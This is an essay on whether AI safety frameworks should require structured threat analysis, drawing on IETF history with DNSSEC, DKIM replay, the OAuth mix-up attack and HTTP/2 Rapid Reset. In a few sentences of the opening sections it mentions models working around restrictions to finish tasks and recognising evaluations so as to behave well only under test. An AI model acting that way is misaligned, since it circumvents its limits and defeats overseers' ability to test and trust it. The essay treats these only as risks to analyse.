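# Should AI safety frameworks require a structured threat analysis before adoption?

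## What a threat analysis is and what the proposal would require

A threat analysis is a written, structured search for ways people could attack or misuse a design, or ways the design could fail with no hostile person involved. It records the defences against each and the risk that remains. For more than twenty years, designers of internet protocols have had to publish a discussion of security with every specification. Developers of the most capable AI models do some of the same work, but largely by choice and each in its own format.

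The proposal would extend to AI a practice already used for the internet. Before a developer's policy on how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and when it will stop training one could take effect, somebody would have to write down, in a form that others can check, how people could misuse the policy or how it could fail. The same requirement would apply to a technical standard before a committee publishes it.

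### The basic terms

Before buying a lock for the front door, a household has to decide whom it wants to keep out. It might reasonably plan for a burglar with a set of picks and five minutes to spare, but not for a police team with a battering ram. That decision is the threat model, a statement of what the attacker is assumed to be able to do and which attacks are in and out of scope. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) gives a threat model two purposes: to identify the threats that concern the designer, and to rule others out explicitly. Ruling threats out is important because almost any protection fails against an attacker with enough time and money, so nobody can call a lock secure or insecure until the household has decided whom it should keep out.

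In the threat analysis that follows, someone goes round the house and lists the ways in: picking the lock, kicking the frame, copying the key while the plumber has it, or breaking the glass beside the door and reaching through to the latch. For each one, the household writes down a defence or admits that it has none. The danger that remains once the defences are in place is the residual risk. The household might accept the risk of a copied key, for example, because changing the lock after every plumber's visit costs too much. If nobody writes that decision down, nobody can tell later whether the household accepted the risk or overlooked it.

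The misuse analysis is the part of a threat analysis that covers people who use the system itself to do harm, as someone might use a working lock to shut another person in. The failure analysis covers harm that arises without a hostile user. Suppose the household, worried that a burglar could reach through the glass, fits a bolt that needs a key on the inside as well. The bolt guards against the burglar but makes it harder for the family to get out in a fire. An analyst who thought only about burglars would miss that risk.

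An attack on an AI model might be the theft of its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Misuse might be a customer asking for help with a biological weapon. Failure includes a model's own unintended actions. For example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a model trained for long-running tasks after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that existing pre-deployment tests had missed.

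The division between hostile and accidental harm is older than the present AI industry. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, separates intentional threats, meaning possible attacks by an intelligent entity such as a criminal organisation, from accidental ones such as human error, equipment malfunction or a flood. A model that works around a restriction to finish its task fits neither category well, because nobody attacked the system and no part broke. This behaviour belongs in the failure analysis, since there is no hostile user, but methods designed for floods and equipment faults may miss it.

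AI developers also use some of these words differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses "threat model" to mean a plausible pathway from an advanced system to catastrophic harm. The glossary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines threat modelling as a process for finding vulnerabilities and anticipating exploitation, misuse or other harm. Both usages are closer to threat analysis than to the protocol designers' threat model. A company can therefore truthfully report that it has threat models for biological weapons and cyberattacks without having stated which attackers and failures it left out of scope.

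### Standards bodies and safety frameworks

A standards body is an organisation in which engineers, companies or governments agree on technical specifications, so that different makers' products work together or reach a common level of quality. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes most of the internet's core protocol standards. It publishes them in a numbered series called RFCs (Requests for Comments), not all of which are standards. Rescorla and Korver's guide, RFC 3552, is a statement of best current practice, and Shirey's glossary, RFC 4949, is informational. Every RFC must contain a section on security considerations. Other bodies, including the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), deal with AI directly, but ISO's existing AI standards don't fit the newest models well. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk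 Management* that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose systems and address narrow ones.

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer publishes how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. METR dates the first to September 2023 and counted twelve by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk unless the developer added protection. The developer runs tests, called evaluations, to find out whether a model is near a threshold. If it is, the developer applies safeguards such as tighter security around the weights, restrictions on use, or a halt. Bengio and colleagues give an example of this if-then rule, in which the developer adds stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create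 and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes a further threshold that developers apply after adding safeguards, to judge whether the residual risk is low enough to release the model or train it further.

Developers derive these thresholds from threat modelling, so most already do some. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that companies have widely adopted it, and lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research as common subjects. The proposal would let someone other than the developer require threat modelling and inspect the result.

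### Three meanings of "before adoption"

Adoption can refer to three different moments, and an argument that works for one of them may fail for another.

A framework takes effect on a set date. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. Before such a date, analysts would examine the policy itself, checking whether a model could pass a threshold between two rounds of testing, whether managers could raise the threshold when a model comes close to it, and whether a model could behave well only under test. The last is a realistic possibility, since Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly identify some tasks as evaluations and behave differently than they would in ordinary use. Most of the questions, though, concern rules and the people who apply them, and a company would face them only when it rewrote its policy.

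A technical standard is adopted when it is published. Many companies then build to the same specification, so a flaw in it passes into all their products, which is a good reason to check it carefully before publication. New versions are infrequent, and the people who wrote the specification are usually best placed to analyse it.

Adoption can also mean that a developer continues training a particular model, or releases it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run" (reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for desirable outputs). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with separate protections for each. An analysis at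 this level covers a single model, so the developer has to repeat it for every model, perhaps several times. It would take the most work but also come closest to the point where harm occurs.

A rule at any of these moments creates a gate, a point at which work may not continue until a required document exists or someone has approved it. Experience with internet standards applies directly only to a gate before a standard is published. It is an analogy for a company policy and a looser analogy for a training run, because protocol designers choose what their protocol does, while nobody can write out in advance everything a trained model will do.

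### The four parts of the proposal

The proposal combines four requirements, and it is possible to accept some of them and reject the rest.

The analysis would have to be structured. Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes threat modelling exercises as a "structured, repeatable process". If a method is repeatable, two analysts who follow it should consider mostly the same threats, and a reader can see which steps they skipped. The alternative is to trust experienced people to think of what matters, which is reasonable because a checklist of known dangers can draw attention away from new ones. Experiments can test whether structure helps people find more threats.

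The analysis would also be mandatory, so some person or body could refuse a framework or standard submitted without one. That body need not be a government, since the IETF imposes its rule as a condition of publication. Company frameworks began as voluntary, and Anthropic (2026) still called its own policy voluntary when it announced a new version in February. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, now obliges large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, but that duty falls short of requiring them to analyse how the framework might fail.

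The proposal would require that outsiders be able to review the threat analysis. Under the OpenAI framework that METR excerpts, an internal advisory group reviews and approves the company's threat models. Bengio and colleagues report a common view that risk analysis finds more when it includes independent review, but also that no standardised external audits of these frameworks exist. A separate choice is whether the reviewers should be the general public, a regulator, or specialists bound to confidentiality. The requirement cannot simply be to publish the analysis, because a full account of how a model could help someone make a pathogen would be useful to a person who wanted to make one.

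Finally, the proposal would require a first version of the analysis before adoption and allow later revisions. Some might reasonably prefer reports after the event, because use reveals problems that nobody foresaw, as it did with the OpenAI model whose access the company paused. Requiring the analysis in advance would cause delay, and the analysis might be out of date by the time the model reaches users.

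The proposal could be adopted in part. A company might voluntarily write a careful analysis before every release but show it to no one, or a legislature might require detailed public reports, but only after an accident. Evidence for one of these arrangements is not necessarily evidence for the full proposal.

### Red-teaming and safety cases

Red-teaming means trying attacks on a system that already exists. The household would hire a locksmith and ask him to get in. Bengio and colleagues say one advantage is that a red team, unlike a standard test, can fit its attacks to the particular system. They also warn that a team that finds nothing has not shown the risk to be low. The locksmith might fail at the front door without ever trying the cellar window. Results vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they run and whether the model has access to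 tools.

A threat analysis lists the possible ways into a system, which a red team can then test. IAPS's *Response to NIST RFI* (2024), a think tank's submission to the US standards agency, noted that practitioners were using "red-teaming" for many distinct techniques and asked for guidance on threat modelling as an essential way to set priorities for red teams. A threat analysis also needs only a design, so analysts can finish it before a standard comes out, when there may be no product to attack.

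A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Someone writing a safety case has a conclusion to support, while a threat analyst looks for ways things could go wrong and may conclude that the defences are inadequate. A convincing safety case needs a list of the dangers the system faces, and it can use red-teaming results as evidence. But a safety case is much harder to produce than a threat analysis. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power. A mandate for threat analysis would require less, because developers would have to state the dangers and the residual risk, but the mandate leaves open whether they must also prove that the risk is acceptable.

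### The kinds of evidence available

The internet offers the longest record of a mandate in operation, but there is no internet designed without the required analysis to compare it with. The record therefore shows the flaws that the analysis missed but not those it prevented. Formal analysis, the mathematical or computer-checked examination of whether a protocol has stated security properties, gives much firmer answers, but only against a stated attacker and for an exactly specified design, which a trained model is not. Experiments can compare people who follow a structured method with people who do not, but they count threats found, and finding more threats need not mean less harm. Company frameworks, laws and standards show what people have promised or must do. The AI incidents of 2026 show what happened in practice, though nobody keeps a matching list of incidents that an analysis prevented.

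The state of the science limits what a required threat analysis could achieve. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI risk. They sort the open problems into three groups: those where experts have not agreed, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but don't do it well enough. A mandate is a natural remedy for the third group. Where experts do not yet know how to measure a danger, a mandate would at most require a developer to say so in writing. That could be of some use to a reviewer, but it would not show how large the danger was.

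## How the IETF made threat analysis a condition of publication

The requirement began as one sentence in a set of formatting instructions. In *Instructions to RFC Authors*, Postel (1993) told authors to include, near the end of every RFC, a section on the security considerations of its main topic. He did not explain what that section should contain, and in his own he wrote that the memo raised no security issues.

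The rule was in place by 1993, earlier than some later writers say. Rescorla and Korver trace it to the 1997 edition of the instructions, and McFadden and Mills (2020), in *Textual Analysis Methodology for Security Considerations Sections*, give 1998. But the 1997 edition, Postel and Reynolds's *Instructions to RFC Authors*, repeated the 1993 sentence word for word. The practice of including a security section is older still. Postel's 1993 memo replaced earlier instructions, and it printed as a sample a joke specification from April 1990 for carrying internet traffic by bird, with a security section that recommends encryption if the birds fly in a tactical environment.

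### From a heading to an analysis

Authors soon found that they could satisfy the rule by writing "security issues are not discussed in this memo". In March 1997 the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the internet's technical design, brought twenty-four people to Bell Labs in New Jersey to discuss security. According to *Report of the IAB Security Architecture Workshop* (Bellovin, 1998), they wanted to keep that phrase out of future RFCs. To do that, they thought, somebody would have to tell authors what an acceptable analysis looked like.

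The workshop's guidelines called for a diligent list of the threats to a protocol, sorted by how each was handled. The protocol might reduce a threat itself or rely on an outside mechanism to do so, or the threat might be irrelevant. If none of these applied, the author had to warn people against using the protocol where such an attack was possible. Bellovin added that published warnings about attacks prove that threats exist but are not a threat analysis, since the analyst has to work out what an attacker would be able to do.

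The participants were much less sure who would do this work. The IETF runs on volunteers, so nobody could order the security specialists to help, and protocol designers often lacked the time, interest or training. The best tool available was the charter, which sets out what a working group will produce and when. Bellovin described it as essentially a contract between the group and the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the committee that approves standards. He offered model wording that would commit a group to analyse its protocols, remove the threats it could and document the rest. He also asked, without answering, what would happen if a group had spent years on a protocol and could not make it secure without rebuilding it.

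Three months later Randall Atkinson edited a draft guide based on the workshop. It was unfinished, with a note that an outline was still needed. But it already had the requirements on firewalls and residual risk that the IETF published six years later in Rescorla and Korver's guide.

Meanwhile, the IETF was deciding that its protocols needed protections as well as descriptions of threats. At a meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, in April 1995, the IESG asked whether standards should support the weak encryption that governments would allow companies to export. Participants overwhelmingly wanted the best security available, regardless of national policy. *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (Schiller, 2002) made this view a formal best practice and extended it to security in general.

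Schiller's requirement applies to the people who build a protocol into products, and lets users switch the security off. His example is a building's heating system. The commands that open and close the vents are hardly secret, but the vents should be able to check who sent them, or an intruder could set the temperature. He also rejects designers' claims that their protocol would only run on protected networks, because such protocols tend to end up on the open internet, and by the time anyone notices it is too late to fix them.

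The disclosure rule and Schiller's rule are separate obligations. An author who reports that a protocol cannot check who sent a message has met the disclosure rule but probably broken Schiller's. Rescorla and Korver note that the IESG will generally refuse to approve a standards-track protocol (one intended to become an official standard) if it lacks strong authentication. The IETF has not relied on disclosure alone since at least 2002, which limits what its experience can show about an AI mandate that required only a written analysis.

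### What RFC 3552 requires

Rescorla and Korver begin their instructions by conceding that a protocol need not withstand every attack. The author's job is to consider as many kinds of attack as possible and report the results. Several of the items that follow contain a capitalised "MUST", which marks an absolute requirement in RFCs.

Scope is the first of these. Authors must list the attacks they have left out of scope "(and why!)". They must then divide the in-scope attacks into those that would succeed against the protocol and those it stops. The designers therefore have to admit in print which attacks work, which a company describing its own product would usually prefer to avoid.

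Authors must consider at least six kinds of attack. In eavesdropping, the attacker reads messages. In a replay, the attacker records a message and sends it again, which can do harm even if he cannot read it. For example, resending an order for a purchase may buy the goods twice. Three more kinds are inserting, deleting and modifying messages. The sixth is the man-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker places himself between two parties who believe they are in direct contact. Authors must also identify possible denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable to its legitimate users. Because this minimum is fixed, a reviewer with no special knowledge of a protocol can notice that the author has forgotten replay.

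Other items deal with assumptions. If a protocol checks users' identities, the author must state what the check depends on. In a sample statement about Unix passwords, Rescorla and Korver note that limits on repeated guessing work only if attackers are impatient. An author who writes that the protocol should run over another security protocol must also specify which protections that other protocol is expected to provide, because designers otherwise tend to assume that somebody else has dealt with the problem.

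The analysis must cover use across the whole internet, without assuming that a firewall (a barrier between an internal network and the outside) will keep attackers away. Rescorla and Korver reason that protocols designed for closed networks later end up on the internet, that networks that look isolated often aren't, and that some of the most serious attackers are insiders whom a firewall does not stop. The 2003 text is slightly less strict than Atkinson's draft here, since an author can meet the requirement by explaining why the open internet is out of scope.

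The last two items carry a lower-case "should", so the IETF guide recommends them but requires the list of attacks. The first is a clear description of the residual risk to users and operators, such as the danger from faulty implementations, from the failure of a related protocol, or from attacks that the specification doesn't address. The second is some discussion of what could go wrong if people misapply the protocol. The difference between recommending and requiring matters here because residual risk is central to the AI proposal.

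Rescorla and Korver tried their own criteria on SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers. The original specification had no security section because none was required when it was written. They expanded the security section of a later version, adding, among other things, a passage on spam that is a misuse analysis in the AI proposal's terms. They wrote that SMTP itself offers no protection against spam because, at the protocol level, an unwanted advertisement looks like any other message and the difference is almost entirely social.

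### The attacker controls the network

Rescorla and Korver also supply a standard threat model, so that authors don't each have to invent one. The attacker has nearly complete control of the communications channel, and can read, remove, alter or forge any packet (the small units in which data travels) without detection. But Rescorla and Korver assume that the computers at either end are uncompromised, because protecting a conversation when one of them has been taken over is extraordinarily difficult. Designers can still try to limit the damage, and they should look more closely at cases where compromising a single machine would undermine the whole protocol, as with a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of others.

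A shared threat model is efficient because reviewers know what every author has assumed, and a designer who wants to assume a weaker attacker has to defend the choice. But every author who adopts the threat model also inherits its blind spot. That would be serious for AI, because the AI system whose behaviour is in doubt runs on one of the computers that the internet's designers chose to trust.

### DNSSEC and the analysis that came a decade late

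The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a machine. Someone who can forge its answers can send people to any machine they choose. DNSSEC, a set of extensions to DNS, adds digital signatures that let a computer check where an answer came from and whether anyone has altered it.

Organised work on DNSSEC began in Houston in November 1993, the month after Postel's instructions appeared. Atkins and Austein (2004), in *Threat Analysis of the Domain Name System (DNS)*, report that the designers settled several questions of scope at that meeting. They declared DNS data public, so attacks that disclose it were out of scope, and they excluded access control. In most of a decade of development, nobody wrote down the attacks that the signatures were supposed to stop. Atkins and Austein had to take them from a paper that Bellovin had written in 1990 but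 not published until 1995.

The rule was in force throughout this time, and the IETF published a DNSSEC specification as an RFC in January 1997. So requiring a security section did not by itself produce a threat analysis, even for a security protocol.

Atkins and Austein wrote "Better late than never" and worked through the attacks. DNSSEC's signatures do well against forged answers. They should also catch most forms of name chaining, in which an attacker slips false information about one name into a reply about another. They don't protect the header of a DNS message. They also don't help against denial of service and may make it worse, because checking signatures takes extra computing and sometimes extra messages. Atkins and Austein thought the main problem with the delay was that nobody could easily judge whether DNSSEC met its design goals, since nobody had specified the goals well.

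It is harder to say whether an earlier analysis would have led to a better protocol. The basic design had not changed since Houston, and much of it held up well when Atkins and Austein finally tested it against a list of attacks. Their account supports the more modest claim that outsiders have little to check a design against without a written list of attacks.

### DKIM, the closest precedent for a gate

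In the summer of 2005, advocates of DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) asked the IETF to charter a working group. DKIM lets the owner of an internet domain sign outgoing email so that the recipient's system can check which domain took responsibility for a message. Russ Housley, one of the two directors of the IETF's security area, told the advocates he would not support a charter until they produced a threat analysis.

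One participant promptly complained on the IETF's mailing list that nobody seemed to have defined "threat analysis". Dave Crocker had raised the same concern at the IETF's general meeting, but in *what is a threat analysis?* (2005) he defended Housley's request. Housley had asked the group who the bad actors are, where they sit in relation to the protocol, and what the designers want to prevent them from doing. Crocker found it painful to answer these questions before chartering, though he expected the work to give the project coherence and focus. He was more worried that people on the DKIM mailing list had almost ignored the questions for two days while they enjoyed arguing about other details.

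The dispute went on for at least another week. A critic argued that these documents are hard to write and review, and that it made no sense to start one without a clear statement of what the IETF wanted. Crocker replied that one area director had made a request of one group, and that a formal rule for the whole IETF would be "a very different matter" and would need clear written guidance. He admitted that the supporters had learned of the requirement only days before their meeting and that he would have liked a written cookbook. Still, he much preferred a sudden demand at the start of a project to one at the end, which he said was more usual.

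Crocker also mentioned that DKIM's supporters did not yet agree on the basic threats it was meant to address. This may be the best evidence in the episode that Housley's demand was useful, because the demand brought out the disagreement before the group had a charter. Crocker reported that the effort of drafting a short answer "was not trivial, but it also wasn't large".

Jim Fenton, an engineer at Cisco, wrote the analysis. In *DKIM Threat Analysis*, a set of slides for an IETF meeting in Vancouver, he explained that he had written the current version to help with the chartering decision. He pointed out that designers can hardly be certain of the threats to a protocol until they have finished designing it, a difficulty that affects any analysis required in advance. He therefore concentrated on the attackers and on weaknesses that any protocol like DKIM would share, and left more detailed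 attacks to the security sections of the specifications. It was also somewhat unclear where to stop. Bribery, one of his examples, could certainly defeat the system but is arguably not a threat to the protocol.

The charter turned Housley's request into a written condition. The group's first deliverable was a detailed threat analysis, and under the charter, "IESG approval of this document is a prerequisite" for submitting the standards-track specifications. DKIM thus went through an informal check before the group existed and a formal one before its standards could go forward. Both took place after early versions were already running on the internet. The charter allowed the group to make changes that would break those versions but didn't encourage it to. For AI, the equivalent would be a review of a policy or standard that companies were already following.

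The finished analysis came out as an RFC in September 2006, while the signature specification was still in progress. Fenton (2006), in *Analysis of Threats Motivating DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM)*, followed the structure of Housley's questions. He described the attackers, from people using commercial bulk-mail tools to well-funded fraudsters who might attack the internet's infrastructure, and then their abilities, location and aims. He also stated what DKIM would not do. For example, a valid signature does not show that the signer is honest, because criminals can register domains and sign their own mail.

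Fenton listed eighteen attacks on the signatures themselves in a table and rated each for impact and likelihood. He rated theft of a domain's private key high in impact and low in likelihood. In "chosen message replay", an attacker with an ordinary email account sends himself a message, receives it back with the provider's signature attached, and forwards the signed copy to many strangers. Fenton rated this medium to high in likelihood but low in impact. He discussed several ways of revoking signatures and concluded that they needed further study.

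The low rating follows from how he defined impact. An attack had low impact if it affected only the verification of isolated individual messages, and a replayed message is a single message however many people receive it. Spammers later exploited replay on a large scale. He had identified the threat and described the method correctly, but his impact scale ignored the number of recipients. A reviewer checking only that every threat had a rating would have missed this flaw.

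### Who enforces the rule

Each of the IETF's technical areas has directors, who together make up most of the IESG. A specification on the standards track cannot become an RFC without the IESG's approval, so an area director who considers a security section inadequate can hold up the document until the author improves it. Housley, who demanded the DKIM analysis, was also the area director responsible for Fenton's document. The written rule does not define how good a section has to be, so the decision depends largely on the director's judgement.

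The directors rely on the security directorate, a group of volunteers who aim to review every document that goes to the IESG. A review can come early enough to change a draft. In March 2026, McCall (2026) gave the verdict "Has issues" in *Early Review of draft-ietf-opsawg-rfc5706bis-03*. That draft would require all future RFCs to include a second compulsory section, on operational considerations, which would cover how people will run a protocol once it is deployed.

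It is hard to find figures on how many documents these reviews cover or how many the IESG has delayed over security, but there are scattered cases. When the IESG was reviewing a draft of Rescorla and Korver's guide, one commenter noted that a working group wanted to advance its protocol for backup routers to the next stage and that the protocol's security section was one of the issues. Cases like this show that reviewers scrutinize the sections, but not how often, or whether delays generally led to better designs or just longer sections.

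Reviewers can also spread the practice without formally requiring it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, asks authors to complete a security questionnaire. Its security lead, Simone Onofri, told them that an explicit threat model makes reviews faster. Sporny (2026) replied that a new set of W3C specifications would include or link to one.

### Counting words in security sections

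Figures on reviews are scarce, but the security sections themselves may also show whether the rule works. McFadden and Mills used two scripts to extract these sections from RFCs published from 2003 to 2019, remove common words and count the rest for each year. They wanted to know whether RFC authors changed their wording after major security incidents on the public internet, and they found no significant change. In both 2004 and 2019, the ten most frequent words included "security", "message", "attack" and "information".

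The frequency of a word is weak evidence of the quality of an analysis, so this does not prove that authors copy old text and learn nothing, though that may be partly true. McFadden and Mills themselves suspected that some sections which simply refer to an earlier RFC are lip service, but a short section that points to a thorough analysis elsewhere could be better than a long one. Counting the word "replay" does not distinguish a sentence that explains a defence from one that dismisses the danger, and it misses any threat that the author overlooked. Authors might also respond to an incident by changing the protocol and describe the new design in much the same vocabulary.

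The counts also have problems. The name of one technology, "xmpp-grid", was among the ten most frequent words of 2019, so a very few documents can probably shift a whole year's result. The word "used" appears in the top ten for 2004, 2009 and 2014, even though it is on the list of words to ignore. The data begin in 2003, the year Rescorla and Korver published their guide, so they can't show whether the guide improved on what came before.

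McFadden and Mills had proposed a second, qualitative stage, in which people would read the sections and group them by their characteristics. In August 2020, they told researchers that they had completed only the word count (Mills and McFadden, 2020, *Analyzing Security Considerations*). Comparing a sample of sections with the flaws later found in the same protocols would test the rule far better.

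### Attempts to revise the guide

Engineers have tried several times to revise the 2003 guide. A workshop on mass surveillance suggested in its 2015 report that the IETF might be ready to start updating it. In August 2016 Yoav Nir and Magnus Westerlund posted a complete replacement for Rescorla and Korver's text, with the attacker model almost unchanged. No working group adopted it, and the draft expired six months later.

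Arkko and Farrell (2020), in *RFC 3552 additions*, next proposed changing the attacker model by telling authors to consider endpoints that are compromised or malicious. They deliberately kept their changes short because everyone in the IETF has to use the guide and most participants cannot spend huge amounts of time on security text. Their draft expired too. Lazanski (2023), in *A User-Focused Internet Threat Model*, also criticized the attacker model for not including the security of endpoints.

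So far the IETF has approved only a narrow addition on the numeric identifiers that protocols generate, which its own record of the process describes as too small to justify a working group. No broader revision was on the security area group's document list in mid-2026. Designers of new protocols still start by assuming that an attacker controls the network and that nobody has broken into the computers, although engineers have been proposing to change the second assumption since at least 2020.

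## Security flaws that surfaced after deployment

The IETF requires protocol designers to publish a security discussion, so anyone who later finds a flaw can check whether the designers anticipated it. Sometimes they did. In other cases they missed the attack, wrote the weakness into the standard, or wrote a sound rule that a programmer then forgot to follow. More threat analysis would help with only some of these failures.

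### DKIM replay: a risk the designers accepted

Before DKIM had a working group, Jim Fenton listed replay in his 2005 slides for the Vancouver meeting as one of a few threats he thought were "inherent in all DKIM-like protocols". A DKIM signature covers a message's content but not its delivery addresses, which travel separately, like the address on an envelope. Someone who holds one signed copy can therefore send it to anybody, and the signature will still be valid.

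In his 2006 analysis, Fenton warned that a network of hijacked computers might replay a message faster than anyone could detect the abuse and cancel the signature. He also explained that replay is hard to prevent because many mailing lists resend signed mail to people the author never addressed, and differ from a spammer only in intent, which no network can determine. Tying each signature to the message's recipients would have stopped replay but interfered with some of this legitimate traffic. According to a later IETF draft that proposed this as an option, the original DKIM specification acknowledged the attack but gave no strategy against it.

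Replay became more valuable as DKIM succeeded, because receiving systems began to use the signing domain's reputation when deciding whether to deliver a message. A spammer who replays a message signed by a respected provider can send thousands or millions of copies under that provider's reputation. According to *DKIM Replay Problem Statement* (Chuang, Crocker and colleagues, 2023), the spam reaches inboxes, filters respond by lowering the provider's reputation, and honest customers' mail starts going to the spam folder. The paper calls the attack commonplace but gives no count of replayed messages.

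They also write that during DKIM's development replay was "only of hypothetical concern". One of them, Dave Crocker, had defended the demand for a threat analysis in 2005. Fenton's ratings don't support their recollection, since he had scored replay low only for impact. But that low score probably made the risk easier to leave unaddressed.

After that, nobody had a duty to look again. *DKIM Replay Problem Statement and Scenarios* (Chuang, 2022) points out that the current DKIM standard, from 2011, has a section defining the vulnerability. In *New work* (IETF, 2022), a mailing-list message from October of that year, engineers asked which part of the organisation should take on the problem, which an industry group had discussed the week before. *DKIM2* (Gondwana, Clayton and Chuang, 2025) argues for a successor in which the signature covers both the sender and the recipient of each copy and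 includes a timestamp. The specification, *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), was still a working-group draft on November 1, 2026, twenty-one years after Fenton's slides.

The threat analysis described the danger accurately but included no condition for reopening the decision, such as a rise in replayed mail or a change in how receivers used signatures. An AI developer that documents and accepts a residual risk could have the same problem unless someone is required to check later whether the reasons for accepting it still hold.

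### The OAuth mix-up attack

OAuth lets a user give one online service limited access to their account on another without sharing their password. The service requesting access, called the client, sends the user to an authorization server, which checks who the user is and returns a code that the client can exchange for access.

OAuth had one of the most thorough threat analyses the IETF has published. In January 2013, three months after the main standard came out, Torsten Lodderstedt, Mark McGloin and Phil Hunt published *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* (RFC 6819), which is about seventy pages long. They assumed that an attacker had unlimited resources and full access to the network between the client and the servers, and that two of the three parties in an OAuth exchange might collude against the third.

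Three years later Daniel Fett, Ralf Küsters and Guido Schmitz published *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (2016), a mathematical study that found several attacks, including one called the mix-up. This attack is possible when a client works with several authorization servers and an attacker controls one of them. The attacker confuses the client about which server the user has chosen. The user logs in at an honest server, which issues a genuine code, and the client passes that code to the attacker. The client had no reliable way to notice, because the honest server's reply did not identify its sender. The researchers reported that attackers could exploit the flaws in practice, though accounts of criminals using the mix-up are hard to find.

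RFC 6819 does cover counterfeit authorization servers that trick users into typing their passwords, but not a dishonest server that the client had legitimately agreed to work with. The most likely reason is that Lodderstedt and his colleagues had imagined a powerful attacker in a simpler setting than the one in which people came to use OAuth. RFC 9700, the IETF's updated security advice for OAuth from January 2025, explains that OAuth at first assumed fixed relationships, in which a client knew its servers' addresses when it was deployed. Clients later came to deal with many servers and sometimes added new ones automatically.

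The fix is small, but nine years passed between the discovery of the attack and the requirement to defend against it. A 2022 specification added a field in which the server identifies itself, and in 2025 RFC 9700 required any client that uses two or more authorization servers to defend against mix-ups. Lodderstedt helped write both the original threat analysis and RFC 9700, and Fett, who had helped find the attack, co-wrote RFC 9700 with him.

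The difference in method only partly explains why formal analysis found the mix-up attack and threat analysis missed it. Fett's team also had three more years of experience with OAuth to draw on, and they chose to model a client with several servers. A formal study that started from the 2013 assumption of one client and one known server would have missed the attack too.

### HTTP/2 Rapid Reset

HTTP/2 is a version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. It carries many requests at once over one connection, each in its own stream. Mike Belshe, Roberto Peon and Martin Thomson published the specification as RFC 7540 in May 2015. In a section on denial of service, they warned that an HTTP/2 connection can demand more of a server than a connection using an earlier version. They listed features that an attacker could overuse, including settings changes, priority messages and large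 numbers of tiny or empty frames (the units in which HTTP/2 sends data), and recommended that implementers track the use of these features and limit it.

The protocol also lets a server limit the number of streams a client can have open at once. A client can cancel a request, for example because the user has closed the page, and its stream immediately stops counting towards the limit. From August 2023, attackers repeatedly sent requests and immediately cancelled them. The server started work on each request, but the number of open streams never came near the limit.

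Google, Cloudflare and Amazon disclosed the attacks together on October 10, 2023. Google measured a peak of 398 million requests per second, more than seven times its previous record. Amazon measured a peak of 155 million, and Cloudflare measured 201 million from a network of only about 20,000 machines.

The 2015 list did not include cancellation, so it is fair to say that the attack was unforeseen. But a server whose programmers had followed the general advice, and watched for any client doing an unreasonable amount of any one thing, might have caught it. A closer warning came in August 2019, when researchers at Netflix and Google disclosed eight ways to exhaust HTTP/2 servers, one of which forced the server to send floods of resets.

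Developers may not follow general advice of this kind. In *A Quic(k) Security Overview*, Tatschner, Peters and colleagues (2023) studied QUIC, a newer protocol on which the next version of HTTP runs. They checked whether thirteen widely used software libraries had acted on ten items from the security section of QUIC's 2021 specification. One item, which resembles the advice for HTTP/2, recommends tracking how much work a peer causes relative to the progress it makes. At least eleven of the thirteen libraries showed no sign of doing so, and another did so only in a special case.

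In another attack, a client acknowledges data it has not yet received, which can cause the sender to overload the network. The problem was already known from TCP, the older protocol that QUIC is designed to replace for much web traffic, but TCP's developers had declined to add a known countermeasure because it slowed things down. The countermeasure is optional in QUIC, and at least ten libraries left it out. By contrast, at least twelve limited the number of streams, as the specification requires.

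Even compulsory wording did not guarantee that libraries added a defence. At least twelve libraries showed no explicit treatment of a weakness in how endpoints reset lost connections, although the specification requires them to avoid it. Tatschner and colleagues searched source code and public discussions for keywords, so they may have missed a defence that a programmer had added under another name. The gap between what the designers recommended and what the libraries did is still too wide for the search method alone to explain. If people read a threat analysis but treat its defences as optional, many of those defences will be missing when an attack happens.

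### KeyTrap: a weakness the standard required

The flaw in DNSSEC, the signatures that protect the internet's naming system, came from following the specification. Atkins and Austein had noted in their belated threat analysis that the extra computing could make denial of service worse. RFC 4033, the introduction to the revised DNSSEC specifications that Austein co-wrote in March 2005, warns in its security section that attackers might overload a resolver, the machine that looks up names for users, by building "needlessly complex signature chains".

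A companion document, RFC 4035, specifies how a resolver checks a signature. Each signature identifies its key by a short numerical tag, but two different keys can have the same tag. If several keys match, the resolver must try each of them until one works or none are left. Later guidance recommends that it reject the data only if every signature fails. These instructions are meant to keep a domain accessible while it replaces its keys, when it may briefly publish old and new ones together.

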